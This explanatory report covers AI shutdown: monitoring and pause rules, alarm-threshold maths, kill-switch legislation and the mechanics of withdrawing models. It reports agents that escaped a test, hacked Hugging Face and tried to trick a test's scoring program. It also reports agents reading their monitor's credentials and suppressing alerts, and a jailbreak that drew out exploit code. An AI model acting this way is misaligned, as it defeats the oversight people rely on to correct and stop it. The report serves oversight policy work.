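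OpenAI has since tried to reduce the time needed both to notice danger and to decide to stop. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the case to automated investigators that use more computing power. These check the model's actions and any written reasoning for signs of theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

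OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. If the activity probably broke a critical security boundary, the system immediately pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

At best, then, a pause would come about an hour after the system detected the activity. There is no stated limit on how long detection could take. An hour would be fast enough for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of 13 hours to gain broad control, but too slow for something like the Slammer worm of 2003, which infected nearly all its victims in ten minutes.

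If staff had treated the 19 July alert as serious and followed the new rule, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, two hours and ten minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. Under the same rule, OpenAI would also have expected responders to pause the test on 27 June, because they knew the activity was real and could not have dismissed the alert as a false alarm.

OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would be ample time for a 30-minute decision. But OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, and had used what it learned to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. A different kind of misconduct would be a harder test, and monitors miss some misconduct in developers' own tests. An earlier page also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had two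 weeks to act on the alert of 27 June.

How much of a model's activity is monitored matters as much as how accurate the monitors are. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models before July, but it did not run those monitors on the ExploitGym tests. It now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, although the figure varies widely between jobs.

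The teams still have to make the decision themselves under this rule. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

### Why people hesitate

OpenAI has not explained why its staff let the test continue on 27 June, but the circumstances suggest some reasons. ExploitGym asks models to break into software, so a model taking it will do things that look like an attack. A responder who traces an alarm to such a test may be relieved to find a harmless explanation. On 27 June the activity did come from the test, but the agents had already gone beyond the systems they were supposed to attack.

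Even a long investigation may not settle what an AI is trying to do. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it. Responders could see that the agents had left their test environment without knowing why, and waiting for an agreed explanation before stopping them would have taken weeks.

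Stopping also causes immediate, visible losses. It can waste days of work on expensive chips and delay a whole team, and if the danger never appears, nobody can be sure the stop was worthwhile. But waiting can make the eventual stop far more disruptive. After the attack, OpenAI suspended much of the research in which its leading models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It acknowledges that the new security work brought "great cost and delays". Stopping one test in June would almost certainly have wasted less time and money.

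People also hesitate when they don't know whether the decision is theirs. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to an alarm, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If the person on call has to find a manager before stopping anything, the decision takes at least as long as the search. Letting her stop a test on her own, and requiring a manager only for the restart, moves the delay to a point where it is much less dangerous.

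In an attack on a whole country, responders may not even know whom to ask. The players in RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents chose their response according to who they thought was attacking. A foreign government, a criminal group and a company that has lost control of its own test call for different measures, and only the company is likely to want to help. Identifying the attacker takes time. During the attack on Hugging Face, the victim and the company responsible spoke on 17 July without realising that they were dealing with the same incident. Defenders can respond sooner by preparing steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as disconnecting affected machines.

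### How many false alarms are worth accepting

A monitor that catches more real dangers will usually raise more false alarms too. Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real and on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss if people ignore a real danger. Stopping is the better choice on average if

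p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

Suppose that stopping a research job needlessly costs $5,000 in lost work and that ignoring a real escape costs $1 million on average. It is then worth stopping the job if an alarm has at least about a 0.5% chance of being real, even though 199 of every 200 such alarms may be false. If ignoring a real escape would cost $1 billion, the threshold falls to about one in 200,000.

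The person on call may weigh a needless stop against a missed danger differently from the company or the public. If she expects as much blame for one as for the other, her threshold is 50%. Few alarms would reach it, because real escapes are rare. Suppose a company runs a million agent jobs a month, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90 of these but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the harmless jobs. That makes about 1,000 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms are real. At the costs above, responders should act on every alarm, but someone with a 50% threshold would act on none. After a few weeks of mostly false alarms, she might also stop reading them carefully.

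The company could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose this cuts false alarms from 1,000 to 100 a month but also cuts the real dangers it catches from 90 to 60. Now 38% of alarms are real, which makes the work less frustrating for responders. The company saves $4.5 million on needless stops, but missing 30 more escapes costs it $30 million. The change therefore loses money overall, unless responders would otherwise ignore the more sensitive monitor.

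Checking an alarm before stopping the system can be worthwhile, but only if the check is short. If a 30-minute check can clear 80% of the noisier monitor's false alarms, it saves an average of about $3,700 per alarm in needless stops. But if the danger is real, the harm may become irreversible during the check. If harm times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 hours, as in the earlier example, the chance of this is 4% for a real danger, and the average loss is about $3,400 per alarm, so the check is barely worth making. A delay of five and a half hours, as on 19 July, would raise the average loss to about $30,000, far more than any check could save.

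If harm came faster, after one hour on average, the 30-minute check would cost an average of about $32,000 per alarm, and stopping at once would be much better. So the right waiting time depends on the AI system. A company might allow 30 minutes for an agent confined to a test network and none for an agent that could release self-spreading software.

A default to stop matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that after 30 minutes, responders have shown that 60 of 100 alarms are false and 10 are real, but still can't explain the other 30. If they may stop only what they know to be dangerous, they stop 10 jobs, whereas under OpenAI's rule they stop 40, including the 30 unexplained ones. The rule also protects the person deciding, who no longer has to justify the interruption by proving there was a danger.

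Shutting jobs down automatically saves the half hour people would spend checking, but every false alarm then stops a job. In the example of the million jobs, an automatic shutdown would interrupt all 1,000 harmless jobs that the monitor flags each month, while people with 30 minutes to check would interrupt 200. The extra 800 stops would cost $4 million.

The calculation changes if a stop is easy to undo. An automatic system could pause a job and save its state while people checked the alarm, then let the job continue. If this reduced the cost of a needless stop from $5,000 to $500, checking before pausing would save less than $400 per alarm and still risk about $3,400, so it would be better to pause first. This works well for research jobs, which can usually wait half an hour, but badly for an AI controlling something that cannot wait, such as the gates of a dam during a flood, where even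 a brief pause could do serious harm.

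## Who can order a shutdown, and how quickly the law works

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is company policy, which the company can change at any time. If a developer refuses to stop its AI system, or takes too long, someone else needs the legal power to force a shutdown. As of early December 2026, the European Commission has that power over models on the EU market. The United States and Britain have no law written specifically for forcing a shutdown, but both have broader laws that might allow it.

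Federal law does not require American companies to keep a way to switch a model off, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* reports. In September, six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that deals largely with internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

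### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to be able to stop a model's output, end all access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The duty would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A new company's first model could therefore be exempt for a year or more, however capable it was, unless the Department of Homeland Security changed the definitions. The department would have to update them within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

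The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The company would have no right to advance notice or a hearing and could appeal only after the order took effect.

| Step | Time the bill allows |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident to the department | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
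| Department determines that a covered incident has occurred | No limit |
| Company saves the weights and records, tells users and confirms that it has obeyed | "As soon as practicable" |
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Secretary replies | 5 days; silence counts as a refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

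A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That would far exceed the daily income of a company that only just met the revenue test. But a company earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more each day than the maximum fine.

Only one of the bill's four kinds of covered incident requires damage, which is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. The other three could let the secretary act before a catastrophe: interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown system, and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. For example, California's attorney general says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated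 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent did this outside a test, and the bill covered its model, the secretary could order a shutdown even if nobody had been harmed.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power to slow or shut down any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the bill's text is narrower and applies only after one of the four events has happened.

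This matters most when people misuse a model. In the earlier pathogen example, the group no longer needs the AI by the time anyone falls ill, so a shutdown that waited for ten deaths would come too late. A government lawyer might argue that the model was already pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but the company could answer that the model was only doing what its user asked.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. The government could reasonably reply that the agents left the test when they entered another company's computers, but a company could dispute that reading during an emergency.

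Even without this exception, the reporting deadline would have been too late for the July attack. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due by 4 August, six days after it shut down the last overlooked copy of the model. If the 15 days had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due by 12 July, a day after the agents entered Hugging Face's machines.

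### Other American proposals and their prospects

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act on a forecast, before any incident. This would help with harms that become irreversible before anyone sees damage, but it would also make a mistaken or politically motivated order easier to defend.

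Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. Neither Kennedy's request nor Kean's introduction of the House bill made a kill switch mandatory, and Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, found little federal progress by 19 November.

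The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it lapses and its sponsors must start again. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding certain duties of their own. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws, but had not published its text as of 26 November.

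Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump threatened before the election to veto Democratic bills. If every member votes, Democrats would need at most 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Some Republicans support shutdown laws, but bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The law firm Crowell & Moring considers both the scope and the timing of any new law uncertain (2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*).

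California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September that asks experts to consider a shutoff for AI systems and independent checks that it works. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among recent proposals for kill switches. The order starts the process of designing a requirement, but it does not create a procedure for stopping a model that is running now.

### What American officials could do now

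Without a new law, officials can ask a company to stop, go to court, or use a law written for another purpose, as the federal government did in June 2026 when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. Asking is quickest and may work well if the company also wants to prevent the harm. But officials can't rely on it if the company disputes the danger or fears that stopping would hurt its business.

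An ordinary lawsuit can be slow. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that it misled the public about safety. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

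Courts can act much faster in an emergency. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within about a day, and occasionally within hours, before the full case begins. The state would need to have evidence ready and persuade the judge that waiting would cause serious harm. During an attack like the one in July, the state might not know which company to sue.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask providers of general-purpose AI models to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In EU product law, withdrawing a product prevents further supply, while recalling it takes it away from people who already have it or disables its use. The Commission would therefore probably need a recall to cut off existing users.

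The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act gives no deadline for this investigation.
2. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk. This step is optional.
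3. The Commission gives the provider at least ten working days to respond to the measure it is considering. If the matter is too urgent, it can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards.
4. The Commission requests the measure if it finds it "necessary and appropriate".
5. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must hear the provider again before imposing the fine.

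The provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court within two months. The decision stays in effect during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

The ordinary procedure's ten working days are too long for an intrusion that takes hours. The urgent procedure has no fixed minimum, but officials would still need enough evidence to justify it. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Two days is much shorter than the 15 days in the AI Kill Switch Act, but still longer than the intrusion times in the earlier sections.

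The Commission's power may not reach a model that a company uses only internally. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), it is unsettled whether even the reporting duty covered the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI says it never put the main model on the market. A recall in Europe could protect users there from a faulty service, but it would not necessarily stop the same model from running in the United States, where agents on a server could continue attacking European companies.

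Nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used the power, because the AI Office publishes nothing about its use, so there is no measured time for a European shutdown.

### The United Kingdom

In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. The government did not back the amendment, but Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs, including Conservatives, and the campaign group Control AI supported it.

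The proposal would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency drills. The drills may have been the most useful part, because a company can easily overestimate how fast it can act if it has never had to find the right person at night, check an order and confirm that every machine has stopped.

The minister would have given operators as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. Notice protects against mistakes, but it adds to stop time if the shutdown waits for the court. Notice could also warn the AI, for example if the AI can read the data centre's email.

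The amendment appears to have failed, since the TechRadar article reports that the government rejected a kill-switch law. It is unclear whether MPs ever voted on Sobel's text.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers wider emergency powers. They can make temporary regulations if an emergency has happened or is about to happen and existing laws may not be enough. The regulations can ban specified activities, and they expire after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. In principle, ministers could use them to stop a data centre within hours. But no government has ever used these powers, even during the Covid pandemic, so it is uncertain how well they would work in an AI emergency. Cutting a data centre's electricity would raise further legal problems.

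### Arguments over the power

The main argument for letting the government order a shutdown is that the company pays for a needless one, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on others. The company may therefore wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. Lieu also argues that the government needs a clear process before an emergency begins. Otherwise officials would lose time working out which law applied and who could sign the order.

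Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks politicians have chosen the wrong remedy and would prefer mandatory monitoring. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. OpenAI noticed the July attack very late, which partly supports his case for monitoring. But monitoring alone isn't enough, because OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. A law could require companies to monitor their systems and to stop them when staff can't explain an alert.

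A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes, or threaten a shutdown to win concessions. The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection by requiring the secretary's order to be proportionate, requiring a report to Congress, and allowing a court to review the decision. But the secretary would also decide the company's first appeal, and could reject it by doing nothing for five days. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. An automatic seven-day limit, as in Britain's emergency law, would force the government to justify a longer shutdown without delaying the initial one.

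**Wrongful shutdown.** Paul worried that a broad law would make doctors build kill switches into software for checking prescriptions. The revenue and computing limits in the AI Kill Switch Act would exclude most small products, but a hospital's software would still fail if it relied on a larger model that the government shut down. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that withdrawing a model could disrupt businesses overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies would face more risk because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

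The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider less drastic measures when it writes its rules: slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup or earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. These steps protect hospitals and power companies only if the backup already works.

A government might sensibly accept some wrongful shutdowns. If stopping a widely used model for a day would cost the country $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, then by the same calculation as for a company's alarms, a shutdown is worth it when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1%. At that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 shutdowns could prove unnecessary. Few governments could keep public support through that many unnecessary ones, which is another reason to begin with a narrow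 measure such as blocking one account or network.

A kill switch would give attackers a new target. If they stole its credentials or successfully forged a government order, they could turn off services that hospitals or banks depend on. The risk is greater if officials can operate the switch remotely. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would keep control of the switch and could confirm an order by calling a known number. That might take five minutes, which is usually soon enough for an intrusion but not for a fast-spreading worm. The company would also have to keep its own models from reaching the controls. In July, OpenAI's agents read stored credentials for the sensors of the tool that was monitoring them.

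DW notes that the AI Kill Switch Act would depend on private companies to cooperate even if it became law. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and many networks, so someone would have to find every copy before shutting it down. This is a serious problem for open-weight models. For a hosted model, an order to the developer avoids the need to find each customer, which helps considerably because many customers could not act quickly themselves. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

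### The fastest lawful route against each harm time

The times in the table apply when officials already know which system is responsible and its developer will not stop it voluntarily. They are estimates because no government has published measured times from an emergency shutdown under these laws.

| Jurisdiction | Fastest route | Harm within minutes | Harm within hours | Harm within weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
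| United States, existing law | Temporary court order | Too slow | Usually too slow | Fast enough, if the evidence satisfies a judge |
| United States, if the AI Kill Switch Act passes | Secretary's emergency order | Too slow | Possible | Fast enough, if a covered incident has occurred |
| European Union | Urgent request under Article 93 | Too slow | Unlikely | Fast enough for a model on the EU market |
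| United Kingdom | Temporary emergency regulations | Too slow | Possible, but untested | Fast enough, if the 2004 Act applies |

Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act were law and a company told the department about an intrusion two hours after it began. Suppose officials then took five hours to establish the facts and consult their colleagues, and the company took another hour to check the order and carry it out. The AI would stop eight hours after the intrusion began, which would be soon enough for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra intrusion in the British test but too late for the fastest attacks. If the company waited a day to report the intrusion, the order would come too late for the typical one as well.

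Gathering facts and consulting take up most of those eight hours, and a government can do some of that work in advance. It could keep a list of people at each developer and cloud company who can carry out an order at any hour, and agree beforehand on which events justify a temporary pause. No official could issue an order in time to prevent a harm that takes minutes, so the law would have to require the company to install an automatic stop and test it before running the system.

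## Withdrawing a model that its developer runs

Once a government or company decides to stop a hosted model, someone has to choose what to switch off. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the options into levels, from the chips and buildings a model needs to the software and network connections through which it acts. Each level allows narrow and broad measures, so an engineer can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one network address or many.

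### Five measures, from narrow to broad

If a customer's agent is using a hosted model to break into a hospital's network, the developer's narrowest option is to end the *session*, the conversation or task the agent is working in. Staff first have to find that session among perhaps millions. Once they end it, the model stops answering there but keeps serving everyone else. But the agent's software can open a new session within seconds and paste in its notes from the old one, and any helpers the agent has started in other sessions keep running.

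Revoking the agent's *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys it logs in with, cuts it off from the model and its tools in every session. This may not work immediately, because some systems keep accepting a key until it expires. The developer can revoke only the keys it controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used keys belonging to Hugging Face and its users, which OpenAI could not revoke by itself. Staff also need a list of agents and what each one can reach. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) describes two products from June that could help: a central catalogue of a company's agents, and a gateway that controls their connections to users, tools and each other. The list would still omit any agent that nobody had entered in the catalogue.

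A developer can instead refuse all requests to the model, so that no agent can get its next action from the model, whichever keys the agent holds. OpenAI's 35-second switch for research models works this way. Training runs and tests may continue if they reach the model by another path, so engineers have to know every path. The agent's own software also keeps running and may send its next request to a different model.

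Ending all of the model's *jobs* on the cluster goes further, because it stops the copies used for training and testing as well as those serving customers. A job is a program that a scheduler, the software that allocates the chips, has assigned to some of them. Schedulers often restart failed jobs automatically, so engineers have to turn that off first. They also need to know which version of the model each job runs, or they may miss one, as OpenAI missed a checkpoint in July.

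Briefly stopping a training run need not cost much. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each and saves its progress every hour. An unplanned stop loses half an hour of work on average, worth $15,000. Leaving the chips idle then costs $30,000 an hour, so idle time accounts for most of the cost of a long stop.

The broadest measure is to lock the weights, by removing permission to read the files or withholding the key that decrypts them. This prevents anyone from starting a new copy, but copies already running may continue because they have loaded the weights into their chips' memory, so engineers have to end those jobs as well. They also need to know where every stored copy is, including backups and files on partners' computers. Locking the weights is better than deleting them if investigators will want to study the model afterwards.

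Even a nearly complete list of a model's copies can have a good chance of missing one. If a model runs in 40 places and each has a 99% chance of being on the list, the chance that the list is complete is only about two in three. One remedy is to make every copy fetch a new permission to run from a central computer at short intervals, such as every five minutes, and shut down if it gets none. Once staff stop issuing permissions, even a copy missing from the list stops within five minutes. But a fault in the central computer would cut off every customer.

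### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

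Americans could lawfully have kept their access, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). If it had already verified their nationalities, it might have needed to cut off only some of them.

Anthropic also knew too little about the danger to choose a narrower measure against it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

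Anthropic's statement gives the time the order arrived. Copies of two status notices, Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), show when Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the suspension. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when his access ended, using a program that sent the model a greeting about once a minute.

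| Event on 12 June | Eastern time | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic receives the order | 5:21 pm | – |
| Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page | 8:50 pm | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| Willison can still use Fable 5 on Anthropic's website and in its coding tool | 9:01 pm | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 9:26 pm | 4 hours 5 minutes |
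| Willison's program gets its first refusal, a minute after its last answer | 9:59 pm | 4 hours 38 minutes |

The model stopped answering Willison 69 minutes after Anthropic announced that it had suspended access. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later. A government waiting for a shutdown would need to run a test like his from several places to confirm it.

By 8:50 pm, Anthropic had decided to cut off all users, so the decision took at most three and a half hours. The cut-off continued for at least 69 minutes after the decision. Anthropic hasn't explained why it took this long. Its lawyers presumably had to read the order, and engineers may have removed the model gradually to avoid breaking other services.

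Anthropic disputed the danger and called the order a misunderstanding, so it might have moved faster against an attack in progress. But if the company in the earlier example of an order under the AI Kill Switch Act took 4 hours 38 minutes, as Anthropic did, instead of one hour, the stop would come more than eleven and a half hours after the intrusion began instead of eight. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra break-in would then be less than four hours from completion.

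### Whether the cloud partners were as fast

A developer can lose time if other companies also serve its model. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* makes this point about OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to turn off ChatGPT and several services for programmers, which ran in data centres around the world, and Microsoft ran its own GPT-4 services. Both companies probably also had experimental copies that nobody had listed systematically.

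Fable 5 had the same complication within a single cloud company. AWS offered it through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS manages, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Anthropic controlled access to Claude Platform but had to ask AWS to cut off access to the model on Bedrock. At launch, Bedrock served the model from Virginia and Stockholm (Channy, 2026), so the request had to cover Europe as well as the United States.

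AWS announced the request 36 minutes after Anthropic's notice and 33 minutes before Willison lost access to Anthropic's service. AWS may therefore have cut off access about as fast as Anthropic, but its announcement and its cut-off may not have happened at the same time. GitHub, a Microsoft company, suspended Fable 5 the same day in all ten Copilot programs and services that had offered it, according to a note GitHub (2026) added to its launch post. Microsoft also offered the model through its Foundry service, for which no cut-off time is public. Google Cloud recorded the model's arrival on 9 June in its release notes but not its removal, although it later told customers that Fable 5 would be "returning soon". People outside these companies therefore cannot tell when the last public access ended.

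When several partners offer the model, the withdrawal is complete only once the slowest has finished. Suppose five companies each take an hour on average to close their route, and their times are independent and exponentially distributed. The last route closes after 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 hours on average, or about 2 hours 17 minutes. A developer can shorten this by agreeing beforehand with each partner who will answer the phone at night and what proof they will accept that an order is real, or by keeping the power to cut off the partners' copies itself.

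Companies that build products on a hosted model matter much less than the companies that run it. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that users who chose Fable 5 in GitLab's chat service got errors until engineers removed it from the menu. Netlify, which hosts websites, reported failing requests only at 4:25 the next morning (Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026)). Requests failed whether or not these companies had reacted. A developer planning a withdrawal therefore needs a list of every company that runs the model, but not of everyone who resells its answers.

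### A broad stop first, a narrow one later

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide from 1 July. The company promised to restore the cloud services as soon as it could, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock the same day. Selected American organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

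During the suspension, Anthropic built a narrower defence against the Amazon technique. Fable 5 already had *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block potentially dangerous hacking. Anthropic trained a better one, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. If the danger had been serious, cutting off all users would have given Anthropic time to prepare this defence. The cutoff took an evening, while testing, training and negotiating with the government took two and a half weeks.

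The danger was probably not serious. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, someone who wanted to attack those vulnerabilities could have used another model, and the withdrawal protected nobody from this technique.

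Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Two of the scale's four criteria measure how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities and for how many tasks. The other two measure how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it, which affects how much time the developer has. For the worst jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it sets no limit on how long that may take.

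### Earlier withdrawals

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in March 2016, 16 hours after releasing it on Twitter, because users had quickly learned to make it post offensive messages. The 16 hours include the time before the first offensive post and the time Microsoft took to notice the problem, decide to withdraw Tay and switch it off. Switching it off probably took little of that time, since Tay was a single experimental bot.

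On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. Second Thoughts recounts that the bot got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, until Microsoft took it down again. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay from the public but kept a working copy, so a testing mistake was enough to reconnect it. A developer that withdraws a model therefore has to guard against restarts for as long as the danger lasts, for example by requiring a second person to approve any new connection to the outside world.

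OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is easier to divide into stages. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend watching how people used it. By Sunday the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began replacing the update with the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

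OpenAI thus needed about two days to notice the problem and decide what to do, and about another day to carry out the decision. That last step took about five times as long as Anthropic's whole response to the order of 12 June, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT running throughout and said it had used the extra time to keep the service stable. Anthropic already had other models in service and could leave Fable 5 users to switch to one of them. A developer that wants to replace a dangerous model without interrupting the service should expect to take longer to stop it than one that accepts a gap.

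### What a withdrawal leaves running

Anthropic and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined Fable 5's safeguards before the model returned to the public. They could do so because Anthropic had withdrawn the model from public use without shutting it down. The order barred foreign employees from using the model but did not require Anthropic to shut it down or delete its weights.

Withdrawing a developer's public products can leave its internal models running. This hardly matters for misuse by the public, but it matters a great deal if the model itself is the danger. Withdrawing OpenAI's public products in July would not have stopped most of the attack on Hugging Face, because an unreleased model was behind it. A developer can also withdraw one version of a model while still training its successor, and if a flaw in the training caused the danger, the successor may be dangerous too.

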